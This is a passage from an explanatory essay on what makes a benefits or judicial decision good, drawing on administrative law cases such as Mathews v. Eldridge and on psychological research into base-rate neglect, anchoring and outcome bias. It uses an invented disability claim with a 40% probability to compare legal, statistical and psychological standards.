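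The result must be reasonable, but English law sets a low standard for this. In *Wednesbury* (1948), a town let a cinema open on Sundays only if it kept out all children under fifteen. The court refused to intervene, since it would strike down only a decision so unreasonable that no reasonable authority could have made it. A refusal of the 40% claim would easily meet this standard. A grant might meet it too, because another sensible official could read the same file and put the probability at 55%.

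Finally, the agency must give reasons where the law requires them. English courts have not recognised a general duty to give reasons, as the House of Lords confirmed in *Doody* (1993), but they require reasons where fairness demands them. In *Doody*, prisoners serving life sentences won the right to know the home secretary's reasons for the length of their minimum terms. Many statutes also require reasons. The reasons can be short, but they must show the claimant how the official resolved the main points in dispute. A letter giving only a system's 40% score for the file would almost certainly fail.

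### A right answer can still be unlawful

A court could set the refusal aside because there was no hearing, even if the refusal was right on the merits. Robert Megarry, an English judge, gave a well-known defence of this in *John v Rees* (1970), where he said the law is full of "open and shut cases which, somehow, were not". A hearing is an official's best chance of finding out that an answer that seems obvious is wrong.

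Legislatures and courts have softened the rule. Since 2015, English judges have had to refuse a remedy if it is highly likely that the outcome would have been much the same without the mistake, unless there is an exceptional public interest in granting one. In *Shinseki v. Sanders* (2009), a case about veterans' disability benefits, the US Supreme Court held that the person challenging a decision must normally show that the agency's error caused harm.

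These rules bring the lawyer closer to the computer scientist, who values a hearing only if it might change the result. They probably make little difference to the invented claim, because with the probability at 40%, an agency would struggle to show that a hearing was highly likely to leave the refusal in place. If the probability based on the file had been 2%, the refusal might well have stood even though the agency broke the law.

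### Appeal and review

A claimant who thinks the agency got the answer wrong needs an appeal on the merits. The person hearing the appeal decides the claim again, often with new evidence. In *Drake v Minister for Immigration and Ethnic Affairs* (1979), an Australian court said that a tribunal hearing such an appeal must reach the "correct or preferable" decision. "Correct" applies where the law allows only one answer, and "preferable" applies where it leaves a choice.

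In judicial review, judges decide only whether a decision was lawful. In *Chief Constable of the North Wales Police v Evans* (1982), a police chief forced out a trainee constable, Evans, because of rumours about his private life, without letting him answer them. The House of Lords ruled that the chief had acted unlawfully, but it didn't order him to take Evans back, because it was not for judges to decide whether Evans should be a policeman.

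Anyone who uses court records as labels has to distinguish appeals on the merits from judicial reviews. A claimant who wins an appeal on the merits has been found entitled to the benefit, while one who wins a judicial review has shown only that the agency broke a rule. *How Much of What Quality?* (Mashaw, 1980) reports that federal courts reversed or sent back nearly half of the US disability refusals that claimants brought to them. A system trained to treat all of those refusals as wrong would learn from many claims whose merits no judge had decided.

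Judges reviewing an official's decision also have to choose how closely to examine it. Under a correctness standard, they decide the question themselves and overturn the official if their answer differs. Under a reasonableness standard, they accept any answer that the official could justify. *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) is now the leading US case on correctness. Fishing companies objected to paying for the government observers on their boats, and the Supreme Court held that judges must use independent judgment about what a statute allows an agency to do.

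By contrast, the Supreme Court of Canada presumed in *Vavilov* (2019) that judges should review officials' decisions for reasonableness, even on most points of law. An official had cancelled the citizenship of Vavilov, who was born in Toronto to Russian spies, because the law excludes children of a foreign government's "employees". The court still ruled for Vavilov, because the official's reasons ignored strong signs that the exclusion covered only children of people with diplomatic privileges. So if two officials read a benefit statute differently, a Canadian court might accept both readings, while a US court would normally pick one.

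Courts in both countries defer more on facts. The US disability statute that Powell quotes makes the agency's findings conclusive if "substantial evidence" supports them, which is a much lower standard than being probably right. A court could therefore uphold the refusal of a claim that its own judges would have granted.

### Continental law and Article 6

Continental legal systems, which rely more on codes than on past judgments, have broadly similar conditions but normally require agencies to give claimants reasons. A French statute of 1979 obliges agencies to explain decisions that go against an individual, and German agencies must, with some exceptions, give reasons for any written decision. In England, a claimant has to find a statute that requires reasons or persuade a judge that fairness requires them.

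German courts also go further into the merits. They investigate the facts themselves, and if the law allows only one result, they can order the agency to grant the claim. They are more forgiving about procedure, since a claimant can't overturn a decision merely because of a procedural mistake that plainly made no difference. But the German code on social benefits makes an exception if the agency left out a hearing that the law required, so hearings get special protection even in a system focused on the right result.

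Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights gives people the right to a fair and public hearing before an independent and impartial tribunal when their civil rights are at stake. In *Salesi v. Italy* (1993), the European Court of Human Rights applied it to a disability allowance. An agency that decides such a claim need not be such a tribunal itself, provided that the claimant can then go to a court with enough power to correct the decision. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and van Domselaar, 2025) explains that Article 6 also obliges judges to give reasons for their judgments and to disclose the relevant documents they hold. It adds that no court has yet said what these duties mean for judges who use AI.

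The Article 6 hearing does not have to be oral. In *Schuler-Zgraggen v. Switzerland* (1993), the Strasbourg court accepted that a dispute over an invalidity pension was technical and better handled in writing.

### Do hard cases have a right answer?

An appeal tribunal looks for the correct answer, but legal philosophers disagree about whether there always is one. H. L. A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that every rule has a core of clear cases and a fringe of doubtful ones. A rule against vehicles in a park clearly bans cars, but may or may not ban roller skates. Hart thought the law does not settle the doubtful cases, so a judge has to use discretion to decide them.

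The US disability test, which asks whether someone is unable to do "any substantial gainful activity", also has borderline cases. Mashaw's example of a perennially marginal case is a semi-skilled man of 55 with high blood pressure and chronic back trouble. He points out that disability is a matter of degree but the decision has to be yes or no, and that officials can decide the closest cases either way without making an error.

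Ronald Dworkin rejected Hart's account, most fully in *Law's Empire* (1986). One of his main examples is *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), in which a young man murdered his grandfather to inherit under his will. The statute on wills appeared to give him the property, but the New York court refused, on the principle that nobody should profit from their own wrong. Dworkin concluded that the law contains principles as well as rules. He thought a judge in a hard case should look for the answer that best fits and justifies the law as a whole, and that this answer is already right even if lawyers never agree on it.

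The American legal realists doubted that either rules or principles explained what judges do. Oliver Wendell Holmes, whom they took as a forerunner, defined the law in 1897 as prophecies of what the courts will in fact do. Later realists disagreed about how predictable the courts were. Jerome Frank stressed the judge's personality, while Karl Llewellyn thought judges responded to similar facts in fairly regular ways.

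These views have different consequences for anyone who trains a system on past judgments. Suppose two careful officials each decide the same 1,000 claims, of which 700 are clear and 300 are so close that each official might as well toss a coin. They will agree on all the clear claims and about half of the close ones, or about 850 in total. On Hart's view, both officials may have done their job perfectly. A system that matched one official's labels 85% of the time could also be faultless, and its builder should mark the close claims as open instead of training it to copy one official's choices.

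On Dworkin's view, one of the officials was wrong on each of the 150 claims where they disagreed. The labels are therefore evidence of the right answers but contain mistakes, which the builder should try to find and correct. That requires an argument about what the law's principles support, which more labels from the same officials won't provide. For a realist like Holmes, a system that predicts the officials well has learned all the law there is. Frank would add that the builder should include the official's name as an input, which would improve the predictions and show claimants how much the outcome depends on who reads their file.

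Hart's view seems the most useful of these for a benefits agency, because it allows for both plain mistakes and permissible disagreement. One complication is that a senior court's choice on a doubtful point binds later judges and so becomes the correct answer for them. Front-line officials don't normally set precedents, so a thousand refusals of people like Mashaw's 55-year-old would show what officials tend to do but wouldn't make it legally right to refuse the next one.

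### Three models of administrative justice

Lawyers also disagree about what an agency is for. Jerry Mashaw studied the US disability programme and, in a 1983 book, defined administrative justice as the qualities of a decision process that give people arguments for accepting its decisions. *A Cultural Analysis of Administrative Justice*, by Halliday and Scott, summarises his three models. Under bureaucratic rationality, the legislature has already chosen who deserves help, and the agency should carry out that choice accurately, consistently and cheaply. Under professional treatment, which takes medicine as its example, someone with the right expertise works out what the client needs and revises that judgment as circumstances change. Under moral judgment, which comes from the courtroom, people must have a full and equal chance to argue for their rights.

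Each model implies a different idea of error:

| Model | What counts as an error | The invented refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic rationality | Paying the ineligible, refusing the eligible, or treating like claims differently | Depends on the 40% and on how bad each mistake is |
| Professional treatment | Failing to apply suitable expertise to the person's needs | Wrong if nobody with clinical training assessed the claimant |
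| Moral judgment | Denying a fair chance to take part | Wrong because the claimant had no hearing |

Bureaucratic rationality is close to the computer scientist's definition, so the dispute between the professions also exists within law. Mashaw found all three models attractive but thought they compete, and that the dominant one tends to drive out the others. For example, an agency that introduces clear rules to make its decisions consistent leaves less room for clinical judgment, and one that gives everybody a long hearing will have less money for benefits.

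Michael Adler thinks Mashaw's list is incomplete and added managerialism, consumerism and markets, in which agencies answer to performance targets, customer complaints and competition respectively. Administrative Law Matters' *Thinking about Administrative Justice* argues that these mostly describe how organisations manage staff and handle complaints, and that Mashaw's models remain the best account of front-line decisions. That seems right for the invented claim. A customer charter might get the claimant a faster and politer letter, but it would not help the official decide whether the claimant is disabled.

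### Weighing the cost of a hearing: Mathews v. Eldridge

The US Supreme Court had to choose between these ideas in *Mathews v. Eldridge*. George Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968 because of chronic anxiety and back strain. In 1972 he filled in a questionnaire, and the state agency collected reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant. The agency wrote to him that he seemed to have recovered, gave its reasons and invited more evidence. Eldridge replied that he had arthritis of the spine rather than a strained back, and that the agency already had enough evidence of his disability. His benefits stopped after July. He could have had an oral hearing later, but he argued that he should get one before his benefits stopped, like the welfare recipients in *Goldberg*. Two lower courts agreed, but the Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to two.

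Powell wrote that courts should generally consider three factors: the private interest at stake; the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly take it away, and how far extra safeguards would reduce that risk; and the government's interest, including cost. He gave no formula, but the factors resemble the computer scientist's test of whether a hearing is worth its cost. On that reading, a hearing is required when

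d × H > C

where d is the amount by which the hearing lowers the probability of a wrongful decision, H is the harm such a decision does, and C is the cost of the hearing.

Powell thought H was smaller than in *Goldberg*. Disability benefits don't depend on poverty, so a recipient may have other income, and anyone who eventually wins gets the missing payments. He admitted the wait was over a year. Justice William Brennan dissented and called the claim of limited harm speculative. According to the hearing transcript he cited, the Eldridges had lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, and the whole family was sleeping in one bed.

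Powell also thought d was small, because most disability decisions depend on doctors' written reports and not on whether a witness is telling the truth. Credibility would matter in some cases, but he held that courts should judge a procedure by "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions". The court therefore evaluated a policy for a whole class of files, much as a computer scientist would.

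Claimants won 58.6% of appeals against reconsidered decisions, but another method of counting put the agency's overall reversal rate at only 3.3%. Powell gave neither figure much weight, partly because claimants could add evidence at any stage. New medical examinations took place in 30% to 40% of the appealed cases, so many reversals may have been due to new evidence rather than an earlier mistake.

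As for C, the agency would have to hold more hearings and keep paying people until their hearings took place. Those payments would encourage nearly everyone to ask for a hearing. Powell warned that the money might eventually come from other claimants who deserved it.

Mashaw's later paper, *How Much of What Quality?*, shows that the value of accuracy depends on the units used to measure it. He puts the value of an average disability claim at about $30,000 and the cost of deciding it at under $500. A change that made decisions 1% more accurate would then be worth $300 a claim, enough to justify spending 60% more on administration. Mashaw rejects this calculation because $30,000 is the same amount of money whether the taxpayer or the claimant has it. A wrongful refusal does harm because the money matters more to a disabled person, and dollars don't measure that difference.

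*The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication* makes Mashaw's broader criticism that the Court attended to technique and neglected the purpose of fair procedure. *Due Process in the Administrative State* (Cass, 1986) reviews the book in which Mashaw develops this point. The Court's approach aims to minimise losses from errors. Applying it seriously requires an enormous amount of information about how procedures work and what people value. Legislatures can gather that information more easily than judges, so the approach gives judges a reason to stop supervising agencies. Mashaw agrees that accuracy matters, but thinks it stands in for something deeper, people's dignity and self-respect.

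If a system never made a mistake, no hearing could reduce its errors, so d would be zero and the formula would never require one. Solum (2004), in *Procedural Justice*, would object that people have reason to accept a decision as binding only if they could take part in making it. Solum's theory gives each party a right to adequate participation and separately requires as much accuracy as a reasonable budget allows.

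Lawson and colleagues reply that the critics have misread the case. The three factors came from the government's brief, which emphasised accuracy because its lawyers expected to win on that ground. A trade union federation that supported Eldridge accepted the factors too. Nobody could use them as a formula, since they have no common unit. In their view, the Court only meant to give lawyers a shared vocabulary for arguing about fairness, which remained the test. Powell's opinion gives them some support. He wrote that the essence of due process is notice of the case against a person and a chance to answer it, and Eldridge had received both in writing.

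This reply is convincing as history, but it does less for claimants today. Lawson and colleagues themselves show that the Supreme Court was treating the factors as a test by 1981 and still did so in 2004. Cass points out that under Mashaw's alternative, claims to respect also have to be weighed against other claims, and nobody has a way to measure them against each other either. Solum's approach avoids part of this problem by requiring some participation and letting cost and accuracy decide only how much more the agency must offer. *Mathews* comes close to this in practice if Powell's remark about notice and reply sets a minimum. In that case, an agency that replaced its officials with an accurate machine would still have to tell claimants what counted against them and consider their answers.

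The factors can also give a different result when the facts change. *Adaptable Due Process* argues that this may have happened with US welfare, where agencies now stop people's benefits based on automated decisions that are hard to challenge, and cuts to legal aid have left recipients unlikely to have a lawyer. But someone has to prove that the facts have changed, and Parkin (2019), in *Dialogic Due Process*, finds that the cost-benefit approach placed heavy burdens of evidence on the people who sue and that the law has stagnated as a result. To get a hearing before an automated system stops their payments, claimants may first have to show a court how often the system is wrong.

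## What does a psychologist mean by a good decision?

A claimant who has to show how often an automated system is wrong might want to compare it with the officials it replaced. Psychologists have measured human judgment for decades, but their conclusions about how good it is have changed greatly. In 1967 Cameron Peterson and Lee Roy Beach reviewed more than 160 experiments on people's grasp of probability and concluded that the mind works much like a statistician. Seven years later, as Lejarraga and Hertwig recount, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman rejected that conclusion, arguing that people rely on a few rules of thumb, or heuristics.

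Kenneth Hammond, an American psychologist who died in 2015, thought that much of the disagreement about human competence arose because the verdict depends on the test of judgment, and researchers used two different tests without saying which. One is correspondence, the agreement between a judgment and the fact it is about. The other is coherence, which Hammond defined as the consistency of the elements of a person's judgment. A psychologist could apply either test to the 40% estimate in the invented benefit claim.

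Whether psychologists test judgments against facts or for coherence often depends on their training. Hammond studied under Egon Brunswik. He kept Brunswik's legacy alive, according to *Kenneth R. Hammond’s contributions to the study of human judgment and decision making* (Dhami and Mumpower, 2018). Brunswik wanted to know how people perceive the world correctly from unreliable clues, so his followers mostly test judgments against facts. Psychologists who start from logic and probability theory mostly test for coherence. They call people incoherent both for contradicting themselves and for breaking a rule of probability that they may never have learned.

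### Base-rate neglect

The choice of test matters a lot in research on base rates. In an experiment that Kahneman and Tversky published in 1973, people read short descriptions of individuals and estimated how likely each one was to be an engineer rather than a lawyer. Some participants were told that the descriptions came from a group of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and others that the group had 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. These proportions made very little difference to their estimates.

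The proportion of engineers to lawyers should have made a large difference according to Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a probability given evidence. The rule multiplies the odds before the evidence by how many times more often the evidence appears when the answer is yes than when it is no. Suppose a description fits engineers four times as often as lawyers. With 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, the odds that the person is an engineer are 30 × 4 to 70, or 120 to 70, which is a probability of about 63%. With 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, the odds are 280 to 30, a probability of about 90%. This is a test of coherence, because researchers can fault the answers without knowing the actual jobs of the people described.

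An official would make the same mistake by keeping the 40% estimate after moving to a district where fewer claimants are entitled.

By 1980 the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel regarded base-rate neglect as an established fact. Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage showed in 1995 that people do better if the problem uses counts, such as "30 out of 100", instead of probabilities, but both researchers still used Bayes's theorem to mark the answers. Jonathan Koehler objected a year later that psychologists had overstated the fallacy, partly because few real situations fit the theorem unambiguously. In the benefit claim, the theorem doesn't determine whether the official should start from the share of entitled people among all claimants, among claimants with bad backs, or among claimants over 50 with bad backs.

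Dunwoody, Goodie and Mahan (2005) used a test of correspondence instead. Over 200 rounds, participants predicted which of two events would happen and earned a point for each correct prediction. They could rely on the base rate (how often each event happened) or on a cue that pointed to one event with limited accuracy. They had to learn from feedback how accurate each source was. For some participants the base rates kept changing while the cue's accuracy stayed the same, and for others it was the reverse. In the long run, relying on either source earned the same number of points.

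The participants then played 100 rounds without feedback. Those who had learned with changing base rates chose the answer that matched the base rate 37% of the time, compared with 56% for those who had learned with stable ones. In a further experiment, relying on one source also earned 10% more in the long run. Participants followed the base rate 69% of the time when it was unstable but paid better, and 26% of the time when it was stable but paid worse.

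So people do use base rates, and they use them more when the base rates have predicted well. Ignoring a base rate can even be sensible if it might change at any moment. But in a related task, the same kind of experience didn't improve people's answers to word problems, so the skill didn't transfer well. An official with years of experience in one district might have a good feel for its base rate and still misuse a figure in a report about another district. The experiment also gave people feedback after every training round, while a benefits official seldom finds out whether a refused claimant was disabled.

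### Biases or useful shortcuts?

Kahneman and Tversky's research programme became known as "heuristics and biases". They thought heuristics were generally useful but sometimes caused severe and systematic errors, which they looked for mainly by testing whether people's judgments were coherent. One such error is the conjunction fallacy, in which people rate two things together as more probable than one of them alone. An official would commit it by thinking that a claimant is more likely to "appeal and win" than to "appeal". Critics complained that the researchers designed their word problems to trap anyone who used a particular heuristic.

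Gigerenzer and colleagues study "fast-and-frugal" heuristics, which deliberately leave out most of the available information. To guess which of two cities is larger, for example, a person might use only the most reliable clue that distinguishes them, such as whether one is a capital. Gigerenzer's group found that rules like this can predict about as well as methods that weigh every clue, provided they suit the environment. The group calls this match "ecological rationality" and prefers correspondence to coherence as a test of a good decision. It also says it concentrates on settings where simple heuristics work well, so its favorable findings about human judgment come from a selected set of tasks, as Kahneman and Tversky's unfavorable ones did.

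In a 1998 essay quoted in the European Association for Decision Making's *Newsletter Spring 2026* (2026), Hammond accused psychologists of a "double standard": they scrutinise how a study chose its participants but "cheerfully generalize their results" to conditions the study never sampled. An experiment that gives a thousand people the same word problem, for example, has sampled only one task.

The choice of test would matter less if people who passed one usually passed the other. Perfectly calibrated probabilities must also be coherent, but real people's judgments aren't perfect. Adam and Reyna (2005) studied experts on sexually transmitted infections and found that some of the experts' judgments were close to the facts while others contained large coherence errors. In a study of golf putting, however, Weiss and colleagues (2009) found a correlation of 0.68 between accuracy and a coherence-based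 measure of performance. Putting is very different from deciding benefit claims, so an agency that has checked only its officials' consistency shouldn't assume that they are accurate.

Both research programmes use more than one test. Kahneman and Tversky's colleagues studied calibration extensively, and Brunswik's followers often measure how consistently people apply their own policies. Dunwoody therefore suggested in 2009 that psychologists use Hammond's terms to classify tests instead of schools.

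### Judging a belief by its usefulness

Dunwoody also thought that Hammond had left out a third criterion, pragmatism, by which a judgment is good if it helps people achieve their goals. The name comes from the philosophical theory that true beliefs are the useful ones. Accuracy usually helps, but Martie Haselton and David Buss have argued that a bias can help too. In their account, men tend to overestimate women's sexual interest because a missed opportunity reduced their ancestors' reproductive success more than a rejection did.

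This resembles the computer scientist's threshold, since in both cases it is better to make more of the less serious mistake. But the computer scientist adjusts the threshold and leaves the probability alone, whereas in Haselton and Buss's account the belief is distorted. For example, an official might overestimate every claimant's chances, so that a true 25% looks like 50%, and pay any claim that seems more likely than not to be valid. This official makes the same decisions as an accurate colleague who pays any claim above 25%. The estimates are bad by the standard of correspondence, but fine by the standard of pragmatism until someone uses them for another purpose, such as forecasting next year's budget.

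Pragmatism also requires deciding whose goals count. Dunwoody meant the goals of the person making the judgment. A judge or official might want to avoid blame or finish work on time, neither of which helps the claimant.

Polonioli (2015), in *The uses and abuses of the coherence-correspondence distinction*, argues that psychologists have stretched Hammond's terms "coherence" and "correspondence" until they cause confusion. Some now use "correspondence" to cover speed, using little information and dealing successfully with others, as well as accuracy. Some call it incoherent to let one factor settle a decision however strongly the others favor a different choice, although a person can do this consistently. Polonioli would drop both terms and distinguish rule-based rationality, which means following the norms of logic, probability and rational choice, from goal-based rationality, which means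 achieving one's aims.

The criticism of loose usage is fair, but the replacement is less useful for courts and agencies. If accuracy becomes one goal among many, an official who is quick and loyal could score well while getting the facts wrong. It seems better to keep "correspondence" for agreement with the facts and to use separate terms for speed and loyalty.

### Judges and numbers

Most of these experiments used students or other members of the public. *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making* (2025) argues that experiments plausibly apply to real judging only if they are fairly realistic and, in particular, use real judges. Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich gave 167 US federal magistrate judges a questionnaire for *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001).

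One question tested whether judges neglect base rates. A barrel at a warehouse breaks loose and injures a passer-by. Workers secure barrels negligently one time in 1,000. A negligently secured barrel breaks loose 90% of the time, and a safely secured one does so 1% of the time. Out of 100,000 barrels, 90 negligently secured ones and 999 safely secured ones break loose, so the probability of negligence is 90 out of 1,089, or about 8%. About 40% of the judges chose the right range, 0–25%, and about as many chose 76–100%. The high answers fail on coherence because they contradict Bayes's theorem. If the stated frequencies were real, they would also fail on correspondence, because a judge who reasoned this way would usually be wrong about who had been negligent.

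Another question tested anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just considered. The judges read about someone badly injured by a truck with faulty brakes, and said how much they would award in damages. Some judges first had to rule on the defendant's request to dismiss the case, which argued that the claim was worth less than the $75,000 minimum for a federal court. The injuries were so serious that the request had no merit, and nearly all the judges rejected it. Judges who had ruled on the request still awarded $882,000 on average, 29% less than the $1,249,000 awarded by judges who had not seen it. The $75,000 figure apparently lowered the awards even though the judges had considered it irrelevant.

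By the correspondence test, this isn't clearly a fault, because there is no independent fact about what the injury is worth, and either average might be reasonable. It is a fault of coherence, because judges who value the same injury differently because of a meritless request are not applying a consistent standard. Each judge saw only one version of the case, so no individual judge contradicted themselves, and the inconsistency appears only between the two groups. A lawyer would simply say that the request was irrelevant to damages. By the pragmatic test, whether this is a fault depends on whose goal one considers, since lower awards frustrate a judge who wants to compensate the victim fully but suit the defendant.

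The experiment shows that a number in a questionnaire can anchor judges when they have no lawyers to challenge it and no time to compare other awards. It doesn't show how large the effect is after a full trial. Judges also resist some errors that affect other adults, so finding a bias in the public doesn't prove that judges share it.

### Bail decisions with a few clues

The scales of justice represent a judge who attends to all the information in a case, weighs the items by importance and combines them. Dhami and Belton conclude in *On getting inside the judge's mind* (2017) that research doesn't support this picture. Some of the evidence comes from English magistrates, mostly unpaid members of the public, who decide whether defendants should stay in custody before trial.

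Mandeep Dhami and Peter Ayton gave magistrates descriptions of invented defendants and compared two kinds of model of the magistrates' bail decisions. One kind weighted all the clues and added them up. The other, which they called the matching heuristic, checked a few clues in order and predicted a harsher option, such as custody, as soon as one pointed that way. If none did, it predicted release without conditions. The matching heuristic fitted the magistrates' decisions at least as well as the more complicated models. When Dhami later observed real hearings in London, a simple rule again fitted well. Its clues were largely other people's decisions, such as whether the prosecution opposed bail and what an earlier court had done.

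The good fit doesn't prove that magistrates think this way. Prosecutors usually look at the charge and the defendant's record before opposing bail, so a magistrate who weighed those carefully could often reach the same decision as one who copied the prosecutor. Even if magistrates do use the simple rule, it isn't obvious that psychologists can call it a fault. The rule is coherent, and it fails on correspondence only if it predicts absconding or new offences worse than a fuller assessment would, which is hard to establish for defendants who stayed in custody. Gigerenzer's group would want to know whether the rule works before criticising it.

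A lawyer can object to the rule because English law requires magistrates to consider factors such as the seriousness of the offence and the defendant's character and ties to the community. On pragmatic grounds, the rule may suit the magistrate better than the public. People tend to judge a decision as bad if it turns out badly (outcome bias), and a magistrate who followed the prosecution's advice has some protection from blame if a released defendant commits a crime.

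### Parole before and after lunch

The best-known study of irrelevant influences on judges, *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), analysed 1,112 parole rulings by experienced Israeli judges. Two food breaks divided the judges' working day into three sessions. They ruled in the prisoner's favour about 65% of the time at the start of each session and almost never at the end. The researchers suggested that making repeated decisions tired the judges, who then chose the easier option of refusing.

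Giving similar prisoners different answers because of the time of day would clearly be a failure of coherence. It would also be an example of the fatigue that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi include among the extraneous influences on human predictions. Correspondence is harder to assess because the study didn't measure whether the judges' predictions about prisoners were less accurate before lunch. The late refusals would fail the pragmatic test if the aim was to release suitable prisoners, even though they might let the judges break for lunch sooner.

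This assumes that prisoners who appeared late in a session were similar to those who appeared early, but Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard found that they weren't. The parole board tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break, and prisoners without a lawyer usually went last. Those prisoners won 15% of their cases, compared with 35% for prisoners with a lawyer. The success rate would therefore fall during a session even if the judges never got tired. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern persisted after they accounted for legal representation.

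Andreas Glöckner raised a different problem in 2016. Favourable rulings took about seven minutes on average and unfavourable ones about five. If a judge with six minutes left before lunch avoids starting a case that looks long, the last case of the session will more often be a refusal. Glöckner simulated judges who planned this way and found that the original analysis had probably overestimated the effect of fatigue.

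Later evidence also points to a smaller effect. *Pretrial release judgments and decision fatigue* (Shroff and Vamvourellis, 2022) examined a large set of hearings in a US city and found that release rates fell modestly in the hours before lunch and dinner but didn't rise again after the meal, which is hard to explain by hunger or tiredness. Psyche's *A lawyer’s view of irrelevant influences in the courtroom* rightly credits the Israeli study with prompting further thought about such influences, but the study is an unreliable measure of how much lunch affects judges' decisions.

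### "Good" decisions and "just" decisions

A judge could meet both of Hammond's criteria, coherence and correspondence, and still treat people unjustly. Suppose a judge always adds a year to the sentences of unemployed defendants. The policy is consistent, and it can't contradict an independent fact about the right sentence because there isn't one.

Dhami devoted a presidential address to this gap at the European Association for Decision Making's 2025 conference. In the published summary, *Presidential address SPUDM 2025*, Dhami (2025) argues that the field has taken too narrow a view of good decisions. It has measured accuracy against a norm or an external fact and valued practical results such as financial gain, but justice isn't part of its foundations. Dhami wants researchers to define a "just" decision as precisely as they have defined a "rational" one.

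The paper's full text doesn't seem to have appeared yet. Mandeep Dhami's staff page at Middlesex University lists it as a 2026 article in *Judgment and Decision Making* but gives no volume number. EconPapers' contents list for the journal, last updated on 25 November 2026, doesn't include it.

Dhami proposes that psychologists treat justice as an outcome worth studying, investigate judges' decisions across criminal and civil law, and examine the algorithms that advise or replace judges. The work on algorithms would include how they process information, how fair their results are and how judges respond to them. In EADM's *Newsletter November 2025* (2025), Dhami adds that the coherence and correspondence schools should study judges together instead of presenting conflicting conclusions.

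Some of the criticism of judges is too strong. Dhami calls their power "unfettered", but judges generally have to give reasons, follow precedent and face appeals. Dhami also says research shows judges can be "both irrational and plain wrong", which roughly means that they can fail on both coherence and correspondence. The barrel question supports the claim of irrationality for many judges, and the anchoring experiment supports it for judges as a group. The bail and parole studies show much less, partly because it is so hard to establish what the right decisions would have been.

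The argument about justice leaves psychologists with a difficult measurement problem, though it doesn't depend on any of these studies. Dhami counts fair outcomes, fair procedures (studied as procedural justice), fair treatment, fair punishment and the repair of harm as parts of justice. A sentence that best repairs the harm to a victim may be lighter than the offender deserves. Psychologists can measure how much people value repair and punishment, but they can't use a survey to establish how much weight a court ought to give to either.

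## Can a decision be good if it turns out badly?

Suppose the agency grants the benefit claim in the invented example after all. It regards a wrongful refusal as three times as bad as a wrongful grant, so a 40% chance that the claimant qualifies is enough to justify granting the claim. Six months later, a specialist examines the claimant and finds that they never met the test. The agency now has to decide whether its official made a bad decision.

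Decision analysts, who advise people on choosing under uncertainty, would say the official did well. Ward Edwards, an American psychologist who helped found the study of decision making, explained why in a panel discussion published in 1984. In a passage that Baron and Hershey quote in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (1988), he describes a decision as a bet, whose quality "must depend on the stakes and the odds, not on the outcome", and he called this "a very familiar elementary point". In the invented case, granting had the lower expected loss, even though six in ten such grants turn out to be mistakes.

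The US National Academies' *What Makes a Good Decision?* (2026), a chapter in a guide that draws on the experience of transport officials, also puts the process above the outcome. It names four components of a good decision. First, the decision should fit the facts. Second, it should fit the values of the decision maker or the organisation. Third, it should be practical, which includes being timely and acceptable to politicians, staff and the public. Fourth, the decision maker should be ready to change course when new information arrives.

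The first two components roughly match Edwards's odds and stakes. The third suits planning a road better than deciding a claim, because an official who refused a benefit to please a politician would be relying on a legally irrelevant factor. The chapter also compares good leaders to poker players, for whom the correct play is the one most likely to win, even if its chance is only 51%. That comparison leaves out the stakes, which are the only reason to grant the 40% claim.

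### Outcome bias and hindsight bias

Baron and Hershey tested whether people outside decision analysis accept Edwards's point. In their first experiment, 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania read 15 short medical cases and rated the thinking behind each decision from 3 (clearly correct, with the opposite choice inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a 55-year-old man had chest pain that stopped him working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decided to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeded, and in another the man died.

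Twenty students rated the decisions in seven pairs of cases that differed only in how things turned out. On average, they rated a decision 0.70 points higher when it ended in success. They rated the success higher in 44.3% of the 140 comparisons, the failure higher in 9.3%, and the two equally in 46.4%. The experiment may have understated the effect, because each student saw both versions and many said they had remembered their earlier rating and repeated it. The researchers asked the last eight students whether outcomes ought to count. Seven said no, but their ratings still depended on the outcome.

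Twenty students is a very small sample. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case online with 692 people, after publicly registering their plan. This time each person saw only one version. The decision's average rating was 1.78 when the operation succeeded and 0.68 when it failed. The gap was 1.10 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the ratings varied) when a physician had made the decision and 0.77 when the patient had. Psychologists usually call anything above 0.8 a large effect. The study provides strong evidence for this one medical story, but it didn't test others.

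Unlike the students, most of the online participants said that they should take the outcome into account, and only 44 said that they shouldn't. Those 44 still rated successful decisions higher, so they broke a rule they accepted. The others apparently didn't accept the rule, which makes it harder to call their ratings a simple mistake. Some of them may have taken "the outcome" to include the risk of death, which does matter. But an agency that defends a decision as a good bet should expect much of the public to disagree about what a good decision is.

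Outcome bias is easy to confuse with hindsight bias, which Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated in 1975. He told people how a story had ended and asked what probability people who didn't know the ending would have given it. Their answers were too high. Hindsight bias distorts the estimate of how likely something was, while outcome bias can affect even people who know the right probability. If the file supported a 40% chance that the claimant qualified, a manager who learns that the claimant didn't, and says the official should have put the chance at 10%, is showing hindsight bias. A manager who accepts the 40% but still marks the official down for the result is showing outcome bias.

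Hindsight bias and outcome bias can work together, since a manager who thinks the mistake was obvious will also think worse of the decision. In an internet study about the 2012 London Olympics, Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch found that the two biases also affect evaluations independently. An agency can limit hindsight bias by making officials write down their estimates at the time, but the bypass experiments suggest that this won't remove outcome bias, because the participants all knew the operation's 8% risk of death and still showed the bias.

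### Outcomes as evidence

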